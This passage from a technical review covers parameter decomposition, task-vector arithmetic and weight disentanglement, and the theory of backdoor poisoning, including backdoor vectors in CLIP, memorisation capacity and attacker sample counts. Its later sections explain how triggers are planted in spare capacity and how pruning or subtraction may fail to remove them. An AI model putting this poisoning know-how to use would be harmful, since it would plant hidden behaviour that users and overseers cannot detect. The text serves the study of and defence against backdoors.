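The third property makes this a much stricter version of the removal test. The components that matter for an input must be enough by themselves and also when any of the others are wholly or partly present. This guards against dismissing components that seem unnecessary only because their effects cancel.

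The approach developed through two methods in 2025. Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition treated each component as a full-sized list of weights. This is expensive, because a thousand components for a model with 67 million weights would need 67 billion numbers. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition made it cheaper by dividing each weight matrix into pieces of the form

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

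Each piece responds to one input pattern, v, and produces one output pattern, u. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, a piece takes 2,000 numbers to store instead of a million. Both matrices in the earlier example have this form. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, which allows for networks that pack many functions into a small space.

Stochastic Parameter Decomposition tests its pieces by removing random combinations of the ones that seem unnecessary for a given input. But random trials can miss rare combinations whose removal would damage the output. Bushnaq and colleagues' method, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition, searches for the most damaging combinations and trains the pieces to withstand them. An extra term for each matrix accounts for any difference between the sum of the pieces and the original weights.

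They applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, whereas earlier work had decomposed toy models or a single layer of GPT-2 small. People could interpret the roles of most of the pieces, usually without grouping them into larger components. In the attention layers, pieces with one clear role often spanned several heads, so the pruning methods that remove whole heads could disrupt several functions at once.

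Bushnaq and colleagues also compared their pieces with transcoders, which are simpler networks trained to imitate a model's layers. Their method generally reproduced the model's output better for a given number of active parts, and was less prone to splitting one function into many narrow ones. They traced how the pieces interact when the model closes brackets or chooses between "his" and "her". As a proof of concept, they edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions, and the edit had the intended effect.

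The successful edit is the most direct evidence that the pieces correspond to something the model uses. The small number of pieces per input is less informative by itself, because the method trains for this. The method also assumes that a network uses different parts on different inputs, so it cannot be a neutral test of whether networks are modular. A function such as closing brackets is also much narrower than a task. Two tasks could each need only a few pieces for any one input and still share most of them across all their inputs.

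## Splitting a weight update into parts for separate data shifts

Parameter decomposition splits all of a network's weights into components, while another approach splits only the change that new training makes to them. A shift is a change in the training data, such as blurred images, new labels, an extra task or images that carry a trigger. If each shift changed the weights by a separate part, an engineer could subtract the part for an unwanted shift and leave the rest alone. In real networks the parts are only approximately separable, and giving each shift its own weights does not guarantee that they are.

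### When the parts add up

Take a network whose weights w₀ minimise a loss L. Mixing a share ε of shifted examples into the data changes the loss to L + ε(L_A − L), where L_A is the loss on the shifted examples. The weights then move by some amount a to a new minimum, where the slope is zero again. To a first approximation that slope is H₀a + εg_A, where H₀ is the matrix of second derivatives of L at w₀ and g_A is the slope of L_A there. Setting it to zero gives

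a ≈ −ε H₀⁻¹ g_A

A second shift, B, contributes its own slope g_B. Training on both shifts moves the weights by about −H₀⁻¹(ε_A g_A + ε_B g_B), which is the sum of the moves each shift would produce alone.

This argument holds only if the weights move so little that slopes and curvature stay nearly constant, and if there is a single minimum nearby. The second condition usually fails in large networks because the loss barely changes in many directions. H₀ then has no proper inverse, and the random order of the training examples helps determine where the weights end up. Poisoned data may break the first condition. Even if triggered images make up only 1% of the set, the network must learn to give nearly all of them a different label, which is a large change in its output.

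### Task vectors and weight disentanglement

Most experiments add updates from separate training runs. Researchers take a pre-trained network with weights w₀, fine-tune one copy on each task, and subtract. The result is a task vector:

τ_A = w_A − w₀

Ilharco and colleagues had found that adding several task vectors to w₀ gives one network that performs several tasks, and that subtracting one makes the network worse at its task. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, set out the property that would make this work perfectly, which they call weight disentanglement. For two tasks with no inputs in common, and scaling factors α and β, it requires

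f(x; w₀ + ατ_A + βτ_B) = f(x; w₀ + ατ_A) if x belongs to task A
f(x; w₀ + ατ_A + βτ_B) = f(x; w₀ + βτ_B) if x belongs to task B
f(x; w₀ + ατ_A + βτ_B) = f(x; w₀) for any other x

The property constrains only outputs, so two updates can satisfy it even if they change the same weights. In the earlier matrix example, the updates [2 2; 2 2] and [1 −1; −1 1] each change all four weights, so their mask overlap is 100%, but their interference is zero because neither changes the output for the other's input.

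Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues define disentanglement error as the share of A's inputs whose predicted class changes when τ_B is added to τ_A, plus the share of B's inputs whose predicted class changes when τ_A is added to τ_B. If adding a digits update changes the predicted class of 8% of car photographs, and adding the cars update changes that of 5% of digits, the error is 0.13.

They tested this on CLIP, a family of networks that match images with text, using eight tasks that included classifying car models, textures, satellite photographs, traffic signs and digits. In the table, "share kept" is the summed network's accuracy divided by that of separately fine-tuned networks, averaged over the tasks.

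| Network | Before fine-tuning | Sum of eight task vectors | Share kept | Sum, linearised | Share kept, linearised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 48.4% | 71.4% | 76.5% | 76.5% | 85.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 55.2% | 75.5% | 80.0% | 81.3% | 86.0% |
| ViT-L/14 | 64.4% | 85.1% | 88.8% | 88.5% | 93.5% |

Subtracting a task vector from ViT-B/32 also worked, lowering average accuracy on the vector's task from 48.4% to 24.0%, but it reduced accuracy on ImageNet from 63.4% to 60.7%.

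The linearised columns come from fine-tuning a simplified version of the network, f(x; w₀) + τ · J(x), where J(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights at w₀. Here the effects of two updates on the output add exactly, but the updates are disentangled only if τ_B · J(x) is also zero on A's inputs. Linearised fine-tuning still did better than ordinary fine-tuning. Subtracting a linearised task vector from ViT-B/32 lowered accuracy on the unwanted task to 10.9%, with about the same loss of accuracy on ImageNet. Ordinary fine-tuning does not stay in this linear regime. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues put the ordinary task vectors into the linearised ViT-B/32, the sum scored only 57.1%.

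Pre-training seems to matter a great deal for combining updates. Starting from random weights, ViT-B/32 averaged 48.5% on the tasks when fine-tuned on each separately. With those updates added together, it scored 5.5%, about the same as the untrained network.

### How much one update disturbs another

Suppose training on shift A has moved the weights to w_A = w₀ + a, a minimum of A's loss. Someone then adds an update b that came from a different shift. Expanding A's loss around w_A gives

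L_A(w_A + b) = L_A(w_A) + g · b + ½ bᵀHb + smaller terms

where g is the slope of L_A at w_A and H is its matrix of second derivatives there. The slope is zero at a minimum, so the loss rises by about

½ bᵀHb = ½ Σᵢⱼ Hᵢⱼ bᵢ bⱼ

The formula depends on the update a only through the point where H is measured, so it doesn't capture whether a and b change the same weights. The increase in A's loss depends on how sensitive that loss is to the weights b changes. If H has 10 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, changing the first weight by 0.2 raises the loss by 0.2, while changing the second by the same amount raises it by 0.002. A task can also be sensitive to weights that its own training never changed, as the cars task in PackNet was to the frozen ImageNet weights. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* similarly describes interference as changing weights that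 are critical to other tasks.

Since b appears twice, halving it cuts the damage to a quarter. This fits Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues' observation that task vectors interfered little near w₀ and much more at scaling factors above 1, and that the best factor was typically below 1. The formula is only a local approximation. Fine-tuning usually stops short of an exact minimum, and a minimum of the training loss is not a minimum of the test loss, so g · b may matter too. For large updates, the "smaller terms" may also be large enough to matter.

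A network with two weights shows the problem in full:

f(x) = w₁ · w₂ · x

Both weights start at 1, so the output is x. Shift A raises w₁ to 1.5 and shift B raises w₂ to 1.5. Either change alone gives an output of 1.5x, a gain of 0.5x. Adding the two gains to the original output would give 2x, but the network with both changes computes 1.5 × 1.5 × x = 2.25x. The extra 0.25x comes from multiplying the two changes together (0.5 × 0.5), which happens because the weights multiply each other.

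Let A's loss at x = 1 be (w₁w₂ − 1.5)², which is zero after A's update. Adding B's update raises the output to 2.25 and the loss to 0.75² = 0.5625. The formula gives the same loss, since the second derivative with respect to w₂ is 2w₁² = 4.5 and ½ × 4.5 × 0.5² = 0.5625. B's update therefore raises A's loss even though the two updates share no weights and their mask overlap is zero.

Whether 2.25 is wrong depends on the data. Suppose shift A divides every input by 1.5, and shift B makes the correct answer 1.5 times larger. If an input undergoes both, the network has to multiply it by 2.25, so adding the weight changes handles the combined shift perfectly. The same sum fails on inputs that have undergone only one shift.

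### Disjoint weights in a real network

Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Task Information for Improved Model Merging and Compression*, ran a full-scale equivalent of the two-weight example. They divided CLIP's weights at random into eight equal groups and fine-tuned each of the same eight image tasks on its own group only. The separate networks averaged 89.8% accuracy, and the network with all eight updates added together scored 68.8%, or 76.6% of that average. Separating the weights made no useful difference, since with ordinary fine-tuning, where every task may change every weight, the combined network kept 77.0% of the separate networks' accuracy.

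Random groups are a harsh test because they ignore which weights suit which task. But the result rules out the idea that task vectors interfere only because they change the same weights. So even if a trigger's update were found in its own set of weights, it could still affect normal behaviour.

### How TALL-masks select weights from a sum

With disjoint groups, anyone who knows the groups can recover a task exactly by keeping its weights and dropping the other changes. Wang and colleagues' method, TALL-masks, attempts the same thing after ordinary fine-tuning. Let S be the sum of all the task vectors. For each task t, the method looks for a mask m_t such that w₀ + m_t ⊙ S is as close as possible to the fine-tuned weights. Each weight is a separate choice. Keeping the summed change leaves an error of |S − τ_t|, and dropping it leaves an error of |τ_t|, so the mask should keep the weight when

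|τ_t| ≥ λ · |S − τ_t|

with λ = 1. In practice Wang and colleagues try values of λ from 0.2 to 0.6 for each task and use the one with the best validation accuracy. A lower λ keeps more weights.

Suppose three tasks change a weight by 0.30, 0.02 and −0.05, which sum to 0.27, and λ = 0.4. The first task's mask keeps the weight because 0.30 is more than 0.4 × 0.03, where 0.03 is the size of the other two tasks' combined change. The second task's mask drops it because 0.02 is less than 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10, and the third's drops it because 0.05 is less than 0.4 × 0.32 = 0.128. Wang and colleagues call a weight that only one task's mask keeps "selfish", and one that no task's mask keeps "catastrophic". They also propose a single mask for all tasks, which removes both kinds from the sum and needs no task label.

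| Network and tasks | Separate networks | Plain sum | Sum with each task's own mask | Sum with the single mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, 8 image tasks | 92.8% | 70.8% | 92.6% | 75.0% |
| ViT-B/32, 20 image tasks | 91.3% | 60.6% | 90.6% | 65.4% |
| ViT-L/14, 20 image tasks | 94.7% | 74.0% | 93.7% | 78.9% |
| T5-large, 11 language tasks | 78.7% | 63.6% | 76.5% | 67.5% |

The masks recover nearly all the lost accuracy. For the 20 tasks on ViT-B/32, they also cut storage from 57.0 to 8.2 gigabits. Wang and colleagues conclude that the sum still contains the information for every task, and that different tasks mostly use different weights.

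Both conclusions need some care. The masks also contain information, up to one bit per weight for each task, and the rule computes them from the same task vectors they are used to recover. The sum and the masks together hold what the tasks need, but this is weaker evidence about the sum alone. Masks of the same size that keep the largest 10% of weights reached 75.3% on the 20-task test, so the choice of weights matters.

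The rule itself partly causes the low overlap. With two tasks, S − τ_A is τ_B, so at λ = 1 each weight goes to whichever task changed it more, and the masks overlap only in ties. Lower values of λ allow more sharing, but the rule still favours the task with the largest change.

"Catastrophic" weights are not necessarily useless either. If eight tasks each raise a weight by 0.1, the sum raises it by 0.8. The test for each task then compares 0.1 with λ × 0.7, which is at least 0.14 for every λ that Wang and colleagues tried. No task keeps the weight, even though all eight changed it in the same way, because the sum is much larger than the change each task made. Deleting selfish weights did not always help. It lowered accuracy when Wang and colleagues merged models with TIES, which already removes small and conflicting changes, and when fine-tuning had trained only a small set of added parameters.

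### Which layers suit which shift

Some data shifts seem to need changes in particular layers. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, fine-tuned one block of layers at a time on a small set of shifted examples and froze the rest. Which block worked best depended on the kind of shift.

| What changed | Example | No fine-tuning | All layers | Best single block |
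|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | CIFAR-10 photographs with noise, blur and similar corruption | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% (first) |
| Features | New varieties of familiar objects | 58.6% | 79.3% | 81.2% (middle) |
| Outputs | CIFAR-10 with the order of the labels reversed | 0% | 85.9% | 93.8% (last layer) |

A two-layer network vᵀφ(Bx), where φ sets negative values to zero, shows why. Suppose corruption turns every input x into Ax, where A is an invertible matrix. Replacing B with BA⁻¹ undoes the corruption exactly. Changing only v may not be enough, because the old first layer can discard information that the corruption has moved to a different part of the input. If the labels are instead multiplied by t, replacing v with tv fits the new labels. Changing only B may fail, because when every entry of v is positive, the output can't be negative, so no B can handle t = −1.

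Lee and colleagues also damaged a trained network by adding noise to one block, then tried to repair it by tuning one block. With noise in the first block, tuning that block restored accuracy to 92.5%, while tuning only the second block, third block or last layer gave 68.8%, 48.0% and 33.7%, respectively. But when the noise was in the last layer, tuning the third block worked about as well as tuning the last layer (92.0% and 91.8%).

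The advantage of tuning one block depends on having little data, since the gap between tuning the first block and tuning the whole network narrowed with more examples. The results show where a small update is enough, but ordinary training may still spread the change over every layer. A backdoor trigger doesn't fit neatly into any of the three categories, because it adds a pattern to the input and changes the label only when that pattern is present.

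### Small updates from reinforcement learning

In language models, the share of weights that training changes depends heavily on the method. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The comparison included methods that learn from pairs of better and worse answers. This training left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, whereas supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, left only 6–15% unchanged.

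The changed weights were spread through almost every layer, whereas updating a single block works well for Lee and colleagues' image shifts. The updates also had over 99% of the maximum possible rank, so they could not be reduced to a few patterns per weight matrix.

"Unchanged" here means a difference of at most 0.00001 between weights stored as bfloat16, a 16-bit format with low precision. For weights near 0.01, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00006 apart, so rounding can erase smaller changes. Some of the apparent sparsity may therefore come from the storage format.

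Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The restricted models matched or beat the originals on every test, averaging 41.9% against 40.3% in one case and 72.2% against 69.8% in the other. More than 90% of their weights ended at the same values as in the originals.

Two runs that differed only in the random seed each changed 36.7% of the weights, and about 60.5% of the weights changed in one run also changed in the other. Of the weights changed in either run, 43% changed in both, compared with 22% expected by chance.

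The sparsity seems to come from the model's familiarity with the data more than from reinforcement learning itself. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers left 91.2% of weights unchanged, while preference training on unfamiliar data left only about 7% unchanged. Removing a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point made almost no difference (68.8% against 69.8%). Familiar data are a small shift, which produces a small update with many entries below the threshold. Poisoned examples with answers the model is unlikely to give would be a larger shift, so there is little reason to expect a backdoor update to be similarly sparse.

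The changed weights are also not necessarily the only ones that could have learned the task. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) used reinforcement learning to train only a random 1% of a model's weights. They tested 20 such random selections, or masks, on small Qwen models with mathematics problems and a sorting task, and nearly every mask matched or beat full training. Any two masks overlapped by about 0.5%, which is the chance level. Performance held up reasonably well when as few as 0.05% of the weights were trained, but dropped sharply at around 0.01%.

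The sparse runs needed learning rates at least 100 times higher, and training collapsed more often. Adewuyi and colleagues explain the sparse runs' success by arguing that each step of reinforcement learning can change the model's behaviour in only a few independent directions, so almost any large enough set of weights can produce the change. They estimate about 44 such directions for one model. That may explain why random masks work, but not why they fail where they do, because 0.01% of that model is still about 49,000 weights, far more than 44.

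So a mask can show where training made a change even if training could have made the same change in other weights. This resembles the earlier finding that separate training runs on one task can produce unrelated tickets.

### Preference training and new conditions for disentanglement

Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, offer an explanation for sparse updates in one kind of preference training. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one. Each pair pushes the weights along

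Φ = β(∇ log p(preferred) − ∇ log p(rejected))

where β is a constant and the gradients are taken at the starting weights. When two responses begin with the same words, the gradients for those words cancel, so fewer weights receive a large push. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly also stop contributing. Their influence is 1/(1 + eᵐ), where m is the margin in favour of the preferred response, and it falls from 0.5 at m = 0 to 0.007 at m = 5.

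Sasaki and Sato found that over 90% of the entries in Φ were close to zero in models with 124 million to 9 billion weights. Their theorem limits the number of weights in the final update direction to the number of influential pairs times the number of weights each pair affects. This limit is loose, because if each pair affects 10% of the weights, eleven influential pairs are enough for the limit to exceed the total number of weights. So for the total update to be sparse, different pairs must also affect many of the same weights.

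They also measured interference between two tasks, being helpful and avoiding harmful content, using the inner product τ_B · Φ on A's examples. On GPT-2, this inner product was 11 to 35 times smaller after DPO than after supervised fine-tuning. A shorter update also gives a smaller inner product, so the ratio is evidence of better separation only if the two updates have comparable lengths.

In *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) look for a property of the pre-trained network that would guarantee disentanglement. They prove that, in the linearised network, it is enough for the two tasks to depend on separate internal features. The output on A's inputs then has no gradient with respect to the weights that B's update changes, so τ_B · J(x) = 0. This condition is stricter than giving each task its own trainable weights, as Wang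 and colleagues' random groups did, because A must not depend on B's weights at all. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks share features.

Separate features would also make the columns of each weight matrix perpendicular across tasks. Liu and colleagues found that the angles between columns in CLIP ViT-B/16 are close to 90°, but this is weak evidence for separate features because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular too. Two random vectors with 768 entries each typically meet within about two degrees of 90°. Randomly initialised networks also have nearly perpendicular columns, yet Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that adding task vectors fails in them. Liu and colleagues' practical method penalises updates whose columns are not perpendicular, and they report that it improves several ways of adding task vectors.

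*Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) takes a more direct approach and adds a penalty on the curvature term to linearised fine-tuning. On ViT-B/16, the penalty lowered the disentanglement error further, to nearly zero when both task vectors had the same scale. Most of the remaining interference appeared at scaling factors above 1.

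### The trigger as a shift

A backdoor fits the definition of weight disentanglement unusually well, because inputs with the trigger and inputs without it do not overlap. Ideally, one part of the update would change the answers on triggered images only. In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) try to obtain that part by subtraction. They fine-tune the same pre-trained CLIP network on a task twice, once with clean data and once with poisoned data, and define

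backdoor vector = w_poisoned − w_clean

Subtracting the clean task vector from the poisoned one gives the difference between the two networks' weights. Adding this difference to the clean network gives the poisoned network exactly, whatever the difference contains, so the return of the backdoor at full strength doesn't show that the difference isolates the backdoor. Adding a scaled-down version is more informative. As Pawlak and colleagues increased the scale of the added vector, attack success rose sharply and clean accuracy stayed level. But accuracy can stay level while the network changes its answers on individual images, which the disentanglement error would detect.

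The backdoor vector is not sparse. Pawlak and colleagues measured its Hoyer sparsity, which is 0 when all entries have the same size and 1 when only one is non-zero. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.330 for a simple fixed trigger and 0.333 for a trigger optimised against the pre-trained network, compared with 0.327 for an ordinary task vector. Normally distributed entries would give about 0.20, and a vector with 10% of its entries equal and the rest zero would give about 0.68.

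The trigger may really be spread over many weights, but training noise could produce the same result. Suppose each run ends at w₀ plus a part for the task, plus a random part that depends on matters such as the order of the examples. The poisoned run also has a part for the trigger. Subtraction removes the task part and leaves

backdoor vector = trigger part + noise of the poisoned run − noise of the clean run

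Pawlak and colleagues' figures suggest that the noise is large. Task vectors from the same task had an average cosine similarity of 0.565 on CIFAR-100, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. If two such vectors from clean runs have equal length, subtracting one from the other leaves a vector √(2 − 2 × 0.565) ≈ 0.93 times as long as either, with no trigger in it. If the trigger part of a backdoor vector were 0.3 times as long as a task vector and perpendicular to that noise, it would account for only about 9% of the backdoor vector's squared length, and the sparsity score would mostly measure the noise. Using the same seed and data order for both runs might reduce the noise, but the poisoned examples would still send training along a different path.

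Similarity between backdoor vectors is better evidence of a shared trigger part, but it has to be compared with the similarity that noise alone would produce. The expected cosine similarity between two differences made of independent noise is zero. It rises to 0.5 if both differences subtract the same clean network, because they then share that network's noise. The measured values were 0.39 to 0.47 for the fixed trigger and 0.60 to 0.72 for optimised ones. Only the values for optimised triggers are too high for noise alone to explain in both cases.

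Transfer between attacks also suggests that their vectors have something in common. Adding one attack's vector strongly affected another attack's success when the two differed only in random seed or patch position, and had less effect when they had different target classes or tasks. Noise doesn't easily explain this pattern. But the optimised triggers exploit weaknesses already in the pre-trained network, and they partly work even on networks never trained on poisoned data. What the vectors share may therefore come from these weaknesses as much as from poisoning.

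Pawlak and colleagues also tested subtraction as a defence against an unknown trigger. They made a backdoor vector with a plain white square and subtracted it from an average of one poisoned and nine clean networks. On 100 ImageNet classes, attack success fell from 84.0% to 66.8%, and clean accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.5%. On CIFAR-100, attack success fell from 27.3% to 20.7%, a smaller change than the standard deviation of 12.1 points in the undefended results.

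The main experiments lack a control that would help interpret all these measurements, namely the difference between two clean networks trained with different seeds, rescaled to the length of the backdoor vector. If subtracting that difference lowered attack success just as much, the defence would work by disturbing the weights in general. If the difference were equally sparse, the sparsity score of 0.33 would not be evidence of anything specific to triggers. If the backdoor vector changed triggered outputs far more than the control did, but changed no more of the clean outputs, that would be much better evidence that subtraction had isolated the trigger.

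## When spare capacity makes a backdoor possible

A trigger can have its own part of an update only if the model can change its answers on triggered inputs while keeping its answers on clean ones. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) defines a quantity that determines when this is possible, at least in an idealised setting. It depends on the model, where the clean data lie, and which triggers the attacker may use. When clean data vary in every direction, the quantity can be zero, yet backdoors can still work. Two theories from 2026 describe how strong the trigger must then be and how much poison the attacker needs.

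### Memorisation capacity

Manoj and Blum consider classifiers that output +1 or −1. Let H be the class of classifiers available to the learner, such as every function that a given network can compute with different weights. Let D be the distribution of clean inputs, and let h* be the classifier that gives the true labels. They assume h* belongs to H.

The class can memorise k extra sets on top of h* if there are k non-empty sets of inputs, X₁ to Xₖ, with no members in common, such that for every choice of labels b₁ to bₖ some classifier ĥ in H satisfies

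ĥ(x) = bᵢ for every x in Xᵢ
P(ĥ(x) = h*(x)) = 1 for x drawn from D

The memorisation capacity is the largest number k of groups of inputs that the model can label in any way while staying correct on clean data. Clean inputs must have zero probability of falling into these groups, because otherwise some labellings would be wrong on clean data.

A trigger's set consists of every clean input whose true label is not the attacker's target, with the trigger added. Manoj and Blum count only these sets when they ask whether a backdoor attack is possible.

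### A trigger in an unused direction

Suppose each input has three coordinates, (x₁, x₂, z). Clean inputs fill a region of the plane z = 0, with x₁ between −1 and 1, and the true label is the sign of x₁. The learner uses a linear classifier, which answers with the sign of

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w_z z

The weights (1, 0, 0) classify every clean input correctly. The attacker's trigger adds 2 to z, which leaves the true label unchanged.

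With w_z now set to 0.6, the clean input (−0.7, 0.4, 0) still scores −0.7, so the answer is negative. With the trigger, the input becomes (−0.7, 0.4, 2) and scores −0.7 + 1.2 = 0.5, so the answer is positive. The hardest input to flip has x₁ = −1 and scores −1 + 2w_z with the trigger, so any w_z above 0.5 sends every triggered input to the positive class. No clean answer changes, because z is zero for all clean inputs.

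Deleting w_z removes the backdoor, again without changing the model's answers on clean inputs. The model can therefore give the triggered inputs either label, so its memorisation capacity is at least 1. The capacity is exactly 1 here because the clean data fix the direction of the other two weights.

Training on clean data leaves w_z at its starting value unless a penalty on large weights shrinks it, because the gradient for w_z is proportional to z, which is 0 on clean data. A model that happened to start with w_z = 0.6 would respond to the trigger without any poisoning.

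Manoj and Blum prove a general version for triggers that add a fixed vector. If inputs have d dimensions and the clean data lie in a subspace of s dimensions, linear classifiers have a memorisation capacity of at least d − s. In the example, d = 3 and s = 2, so the capacity is at least 1. If inputs had 100 dimensions and the clean data lay in a subspace of 60, an attacker could plant at least 40 triggers. The proof gives each trigger its own direction at right angles to the clean data, and makes the classifier's weight along that direction large enough to outweigh the score of any clean input.

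The attacker can choose a trigger at random without knowing which directions are free, because in many dimensions a random direction is nearly at right angles to any small subspace. A random trigger of length 1 works with probability at least 1 − δ once d is on the order of s · log(s/δ)/γ², where γ is the margin, the smallest distance between a clean input and the decision boundary. For s = 10, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.5, that is about 210 dimensions, up to a constant factor.

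Real images can have unused directions too. Some pixels near the edges of MNIST images are black in every training example, so a bright pixel there is a trigger of this kind.

### Why one is enough and zero is not

If the memorisation capacity for the allowed triggers is at least 1, a backdoor attack exists. The argument has three steps:

1. Some classifier in H is right on clean data and gives the target label to the whole triggered set, so it makes no errors on the poisoned training data.
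2. The learner looks for a classifier with no training errors. It may find a different one, but whatever it finds also fits every poisoned example.
3. With enough examples from a distribution, any classifier in H that fits them all will make few errors on new examples from that distribution. This applies to the clean and the triggered examples separately, so the classifier does well on clean inputs and gives the target label to most new triggered ones.

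How many examples are enough depends on the VC dimension of H, the largest number of points that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. Linear classifiers like the one in the example have a VC dimension of 3. They can produce all eight labellings of the points (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), but not all sixteen labellings of any four points.

An attacker needs on the order of (VC dimension + log(1/δ))/ε poisoned examples for the attack to succeed on at least a share 1 − ε of triggered inputs, with probability 1 − δ. With a VC dimension of 3, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that is about 150 examples, up to a constant factor. The formula does not depend on the number of clean examples, so 150 poisoned examples would make up 13% of a training set with 1,000 clean examples but 0.015% of one with a million.

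A capacity of k allows k triggers at once, each with its own target label, because the model can label the k triggered sets independently. The number of poisoned examples per trigger grows only with the logarithm of k.

The capacity can't exceed the VC dimension. If H can label k sets in every possible way, it can do the same for k points, one from each set, so its VC dimension is at least k.

A capacity of zero rules out a backdoor in Manoj and Blum's sense, which requires that the attack can be made as reliable as the attacker likes without any loss on clean data. If such an attack existed, clean inputs would have zero probability of falling in the triggered set, because the backdoored classifier mislabels everything in that set. h* would give the triggered set one label and the backdoored classifier would give it the other, while both would be right on clean data. The class could therefore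 memorise that set, so its capacity would be at least 1, which contradicts the assumption that it is zero.

### The same model with different data

Linear classifiers with d weights have a VC dimension of d whatever the data look like. Their memorisation capacity can be anywhere from zero to d:

| Where the clean data lie | Memorisation capacity |
|---|---|
| All at one point, the origin | d |
| In a subspace of s dimensions | At least d − s |
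| Throughout a convex region of d dimensions | 0 |

In the last case, Manoj and Blum assume that every small ball inside the region has a nonzero probability of containing a clean input. Tilting the decision boundary even slightly then changes how some clean inputs are classified, so no other linear classifier matches the true one on clean data.

More flexible classifiers can have spare capacity even when clean data fill the whole input space. Suppose the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the learner uses functions that change sign at most d times. If the true function changes sign s times, the spare capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down, because memorising each extra point takes up to two sign changes, one to switch to the new label and one to switch back. With one true sign change and five allowed, the learner can memorise two extra points.

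A single point has zero probability, so a backdoor triggered only at that point doesn't reduce clean accuracy. The trigger is odd, though, because the attacker would have to replace every input with exactly the same number.

### What pruning has to remove

Deleting a weight reduces the memorisation capacity only if the extra behaviour needs that weight. In the three-dimensional example, deleting either w₂ or w_z leaves two weights, but the backdoor still works after deleting w₂ and not after deleting w_z. The effective parameter count therefore does not show which behaviour the remaining weights support.

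Magnitude pruning deletes the smallest weights first, so whether it removes the backdoor depends on the strength of the trigger. With weights (1, 0, 0.6), it deletes w₂ first and w_z second, which leaves only the normal behaviour. But if the trigger adds 0.5 to z instead of 2, w_z has to be above 2 to flip every input. With weights (1, 0, 2.1), magnitude pruning deletes w₁ before w_z, which destroys the main task and keeps the response to the trigger. In deep networks, the size of a weight is harder to interpret, because you can often scale one layer up and the next down without changing the output.

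### How much the assumptions matter

The theory requires that the trigger leave the true label unchanged. Otherwise an attacker could paste an aeroplane over the whole picture, and "aeroplane" would be the correct label. The theory also assumes that a perfect classifier is available. Real classifiers already misclassify some inputs after changes that preserve the label, and Pawlak and colleagues' optimised triggers partly worked on networks that had not been trained on poisoned data. The success of such a trigger is therefore not necessarily evidence that the network used spare capacity to store it.

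The assumption of zero training error is more restrictive. Manoj and Blum show that a linear learner with a limit on its weights may be unable to fit the poison. Suppose the learner is trained to score every example at least 1 on the correct side, with a weight vector of length at most 1/γ, where γ is now the largest margin any linear classifier achieves on the clean data. To flip a negative input, the trigger has to raise its score from −1 or less to at least +1, a change of at least 2. But a trigger of length at most γ can change the score by at most γ × 1/γ = 1. With enough clean and poisoned examples, some training error must remain, which may be a sign that something is wrong.

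A learner that knows which triggers are allowed can also require each input to get the same label with and without each trigger. In the example, the clean input (−0.7, 0.4, 0), labelled negative, then conflicts with the poisoned input (−0.7, 0.4, 2), labelled positive. Manoj and Blum prove that, given enough data, such a learner either becomes robust to the triggers or detects that the training set is corrupt. In their MNIST experiment, training error rose with the share of poisoned examples, as expected.

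For deep networks, zero training error is much weaker evidence of how the network will treat new triggered inputs. The VC dimension of a neural network is typically at least on the order of its number of weights. For a LeNet with 266,000 weights and ε = 0.05, the formula would require more than five million poisoned examples, while MNIST has only 60,000 training images. Such a network could memorise each poisoned image separately and ignore the trigger on new ones. In practice, networks learn the trigger from far fewer examples. The theorem doesn't explain why, and Manoj and Blum acknowledge that VC arguments do not account for how neural networks generalise.

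The most fragile assumption is exact agreement on clean data. Suppose z in the three-dimensional example varies evenly between −0.1 and 0.1 instead of staying constant, while x₁ varies evenly between −1 and 1. Any non-zero w_z now changes some clean answers, so the memorisation capacity drops from 1 to zero. Yet w_z = 0.6 changes only 1.5% of clean answers, all close to the boundary, and still flips every triggered negative input. If z varies only between −0.01 and 0.01, the share of clean answers changed falls to 0.15%, which a test on clean data would probably miss.

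A learner that minimises the number of training errors would learn this backdoor rather than ignore the poison once there are more than 1.5 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones. The share of poison hardly matters in Manoj and Blum's theory, but it becomes important as soon as fitting the trigger causes errors on clean examples.

### Why a stronger trigger can work less well

The two 2026 theories of this trade-off use the same kind of data. Each class is a cloud of points with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) spread, one centred at μ and the other at −μ. The attacker takes some points from one class, moves them a distance α in a trigger direction v, and changes their labels. The clouds extend in every direction, leaving none unused, and they overlap, so no classifier is perfect.

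In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) study linear classifiers with a penalty on large weights. They vary the trigger's strength in the training data but keep it fixed at test time. This setup fits, for example, an attacker who can alter training images freely but can only put a small sticker on a real stop sign.

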